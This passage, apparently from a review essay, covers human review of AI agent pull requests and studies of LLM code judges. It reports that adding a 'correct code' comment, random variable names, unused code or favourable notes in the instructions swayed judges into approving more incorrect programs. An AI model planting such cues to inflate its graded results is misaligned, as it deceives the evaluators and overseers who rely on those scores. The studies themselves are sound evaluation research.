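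Agent PRs get more independent review than human PRs if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. That developer was the only person who looked at the code in 40.1% of agent PRs, while for 21.5% of human PRs, their own developer was the only one who looked. Neither way of counting measures how closely anyone read the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, particularly among less experienced reviewers.

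### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can read patches much faster than a person can, so benchmarks such as FrontierCode use one to apply their criteria for readability and idiom. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) reviews a comparison in which some LLM judges' scores correlated fairly well with human scores for translating, writing and summarising code, though less so on some tasks than on others. In another study it reviews, large commercial models were the most reliable judges, and smaller ones often accepted incorrect code.

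LLMs classified the reasons for commits about as well as people did. Readability scores come closer to measuring taste, but Kadam's review found that those from LLMs matched human ratings poorly.

A judge could also agree with experts partly because both respond to the code's polish rather than its quality. To find out what a judge responds to, researchers change how the code looks without changing what it does.

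### Changing the comments and names

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution for each. They removed all the comments, then asked six models whether each program was correct. Next they made small changes that didn't affect what the program did. One change added the comment "correct code" at the top, another replaced every variable name with 24 random letters, a third added comments describing the wrong task, and a fourth added a remark such as "I'm new to coding".

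The table gives the results for Python. The first number in each cell is the share of correct programs that the model approved, and the second is the share of incorrect programs that it approved.

| Judge | Original code | "Correct code" comment | Random names | Comments on the wrong task | Novice comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% / 37% | 92% / 49% | 87% / 45% | 61% / 18% | 80% / 29% |
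| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% / 37% | 88% / 48% | 84% / 48% | 69% / 24% | 76% / 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% / 19% | 83% / 35% | 73% / 31% | 49% / 15% | 53% / 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% / 17% | 83% / 42% | 50% / 18% | 25% / 7% | 50% / 15% |

An uninformative two-word comment made every model approve more incorrect programs. The share rose from 19% to 35% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 17% to 42% for Llama.

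The same comment also made the models approve more correct programs, so it mainly made them more lenient. Averaged over correct and incorrect programs, their accuracy changed little, from about 2 points worse for GPT-4o to 4 points better for Llama. If every program had the comment, a ranking of programs might not change much. But when only some programs have it, or when a benchmark sets a fixed pass mark, a favorable description in a patch can improve its result.

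The results for variable names don't fit the idea that models simply favor polished code. Three of the four models in the table became clearly more likely to approve code when its variables had random letters for names, which a person would find much harder to read than `total_sum`. In a further test, Gemini 2.0 Flash was stricter with single-letter names but more lenient with random names of two or more letters, and its leniency increased with the length of the name. Moon and colleagues suggest that the model may treat long names as a sign of sophistication, but their experiment doesn't establish the reason.

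Adding code that never runs had a similar effect, even though such code is a well-known maintainability problem. Gemini approved 37% of the original incorrect Python programs, and 53% after the researchers inserted eight unused functions.

The novice comment had a similar effect to the junior title at Microsoft. Claude 3.5 Sonnet approved 64% of the correct Python programs without the comment and 53% with it. A comment suggesting that an expert wrote the code had much smaller and less consistent effects.

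Moon and colleagues also told Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict. This made the model less sensitive to most of the changes, but its accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from about 72% to 67%. The model reasoned about the tests without running them.

These judges were deciding whether short contest programs were correct, a question with a definite answer, so their errors are easy to count. A judge of maintainability might be easier to sway because it has no such answer to check itself against. But names and comments are part of what makes code maintainable, so such a judge should respond to them and mark down the program with random names. The test by Moon and colleagues doesn't show whether it would.

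### Changing only the judge's instructions

Zhao and colleagues changed what they told the judge about the code without changing the code itself. Each judge saw two answers to a programming task, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the better one. The instructions included a note on each answer, and the note on the first answer usually sounded more favourable. The researchers tested every pair in both orders, so the more favourable note described the right answer half of the time.

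Here are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 2,103 pairs of programs. The last column was calculated from the other two.

| Note on the first program | Accuracy when the first was right | Accuracy when the second was right | How often it picked the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% | 46% |
| Refined for clarity and correctness | 76.7% | 65.5% | 56% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 55% |
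| Preferred by 90% of developers | 61.3% | 76.0% | 43% |
| Extended, highly detailed response | 57.6% | 80.2% | 39% |

Calling a program "refined" changed about one in ten of the model's choices. As with the "correct code" comment, average accuracy hardly changed, at 71.5% without the note and 71.1% with it, because the model followed the note over the evidence in some pairs and was helped by it by chance in about as many others. The effect was stronger where the code was harder to judge. On the hardest repair tasks, the note raised accuracy from 43% to 62% when it described the right answer and lowered it from 55% to 37% when it described the wrong one.

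The notes about popularity and length worked against the program they described, contrary to most accounts of LLM bias. A note also had a negative effect with a commercial GPT model on one task, where accuracy fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when the instructions described the correct test case as having "rich formatting and engaging trivia". Anyone correcting for such biases has to measure them for the particular judge and task, because a general rule such as "models favor long answers" may get the direction of the bias wrong.

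It is partly reasonable for a judge to give the word "refined" some weight, because such a note would usually be true in ordinary life. The small model, in a general-purpose Qwen setup, also gave its verdict in the required form only about 44% of the time, so some of the differences could come from which pairs it answered.

Most of the judges in these two studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested Claude 5.5 models as reviewers on patches that look plausible but are wrong. Their method shows how hard it is to test AI judgment without relying on it. For one part of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified what the reviews said, Opus settled their disagreements, and no person checked the result. Opus was also one of the reviewers being tested, so if it has a blind spot as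 a reviewer, it may have the same one when it classifies reviews.

### Crossing polish with quality

None of these studies varies polish and design separately for human reviewers and then counts what they miss. Such an experiment would need four versions of each patch. The two `LOG_WARNING()` patches could supply the sound and the flawed design, each in a plain and a polished form. Each reviewer would see only one version.

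The polish would have to be the same for both designs. *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (2025) suggests a way to do this. People in that study ranked AI-written review comments above human ones, and smoother wording may have swayed them even though they were told to ignore style. The researchers therefore propose having an AI polish the human comments too, then checking that the judges can't tell which are which. Experimenters could do the same with patches by having one model tidy the comments, formatting and description of every patch, then running tests to confirm that the code still does the same thing.

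The first outcome would be how many design flaws reviewers find. Let $h$ be the share of flawed patches in which they find the flaw, and $f$ the share of sound patches in which they object to a flaw that isn't there. The difference $h - f$ measures how well they tell the two apart, and the harm done by polish is

$$(h - f)_{\text{plain}} - (h - f)_{\text{polished}}$$

Suppose reviewers find 50% of the flaws in plain code and raise false alarms on 20% of the sound patches. If polish lowers these figures to 40% and 10%, the reviewers have become more lenient but can tell good designs from bad ones as well as before. If polish lowers only the first figure, to 40%, it has hidden some of the flaws. Approval rates alone can't distinguish these two cases.

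Detecting the second case with 80% probability would take about 2,500 independent reviews. Butler and colleagues collected 1,788, so a large company, or a few together, could run the experiment. Randomly giving some reviewers five minutes and others thirty would also test the effect of haste, but would require more reviews. LLM judges could review the same patches at very little extra cost.

The second outcome would be how long each version takes to change later. Other developers, who had not seen the reviews, would each receive one version and a follow-up task, such as sending all warnings to a log file. Their times would show whether the flaw mattered and whether the polish was only superficial. Suppose the flawed patch includes a neat comment explaining that continuation lines go straight to `std::cerr` to avoid repeating the prefix. That comment might reassure a reviewer who should have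 objected. But the next maintainer would also learn from it about a dependency that the plain version leaves hidden, which could save them most of the extra work.
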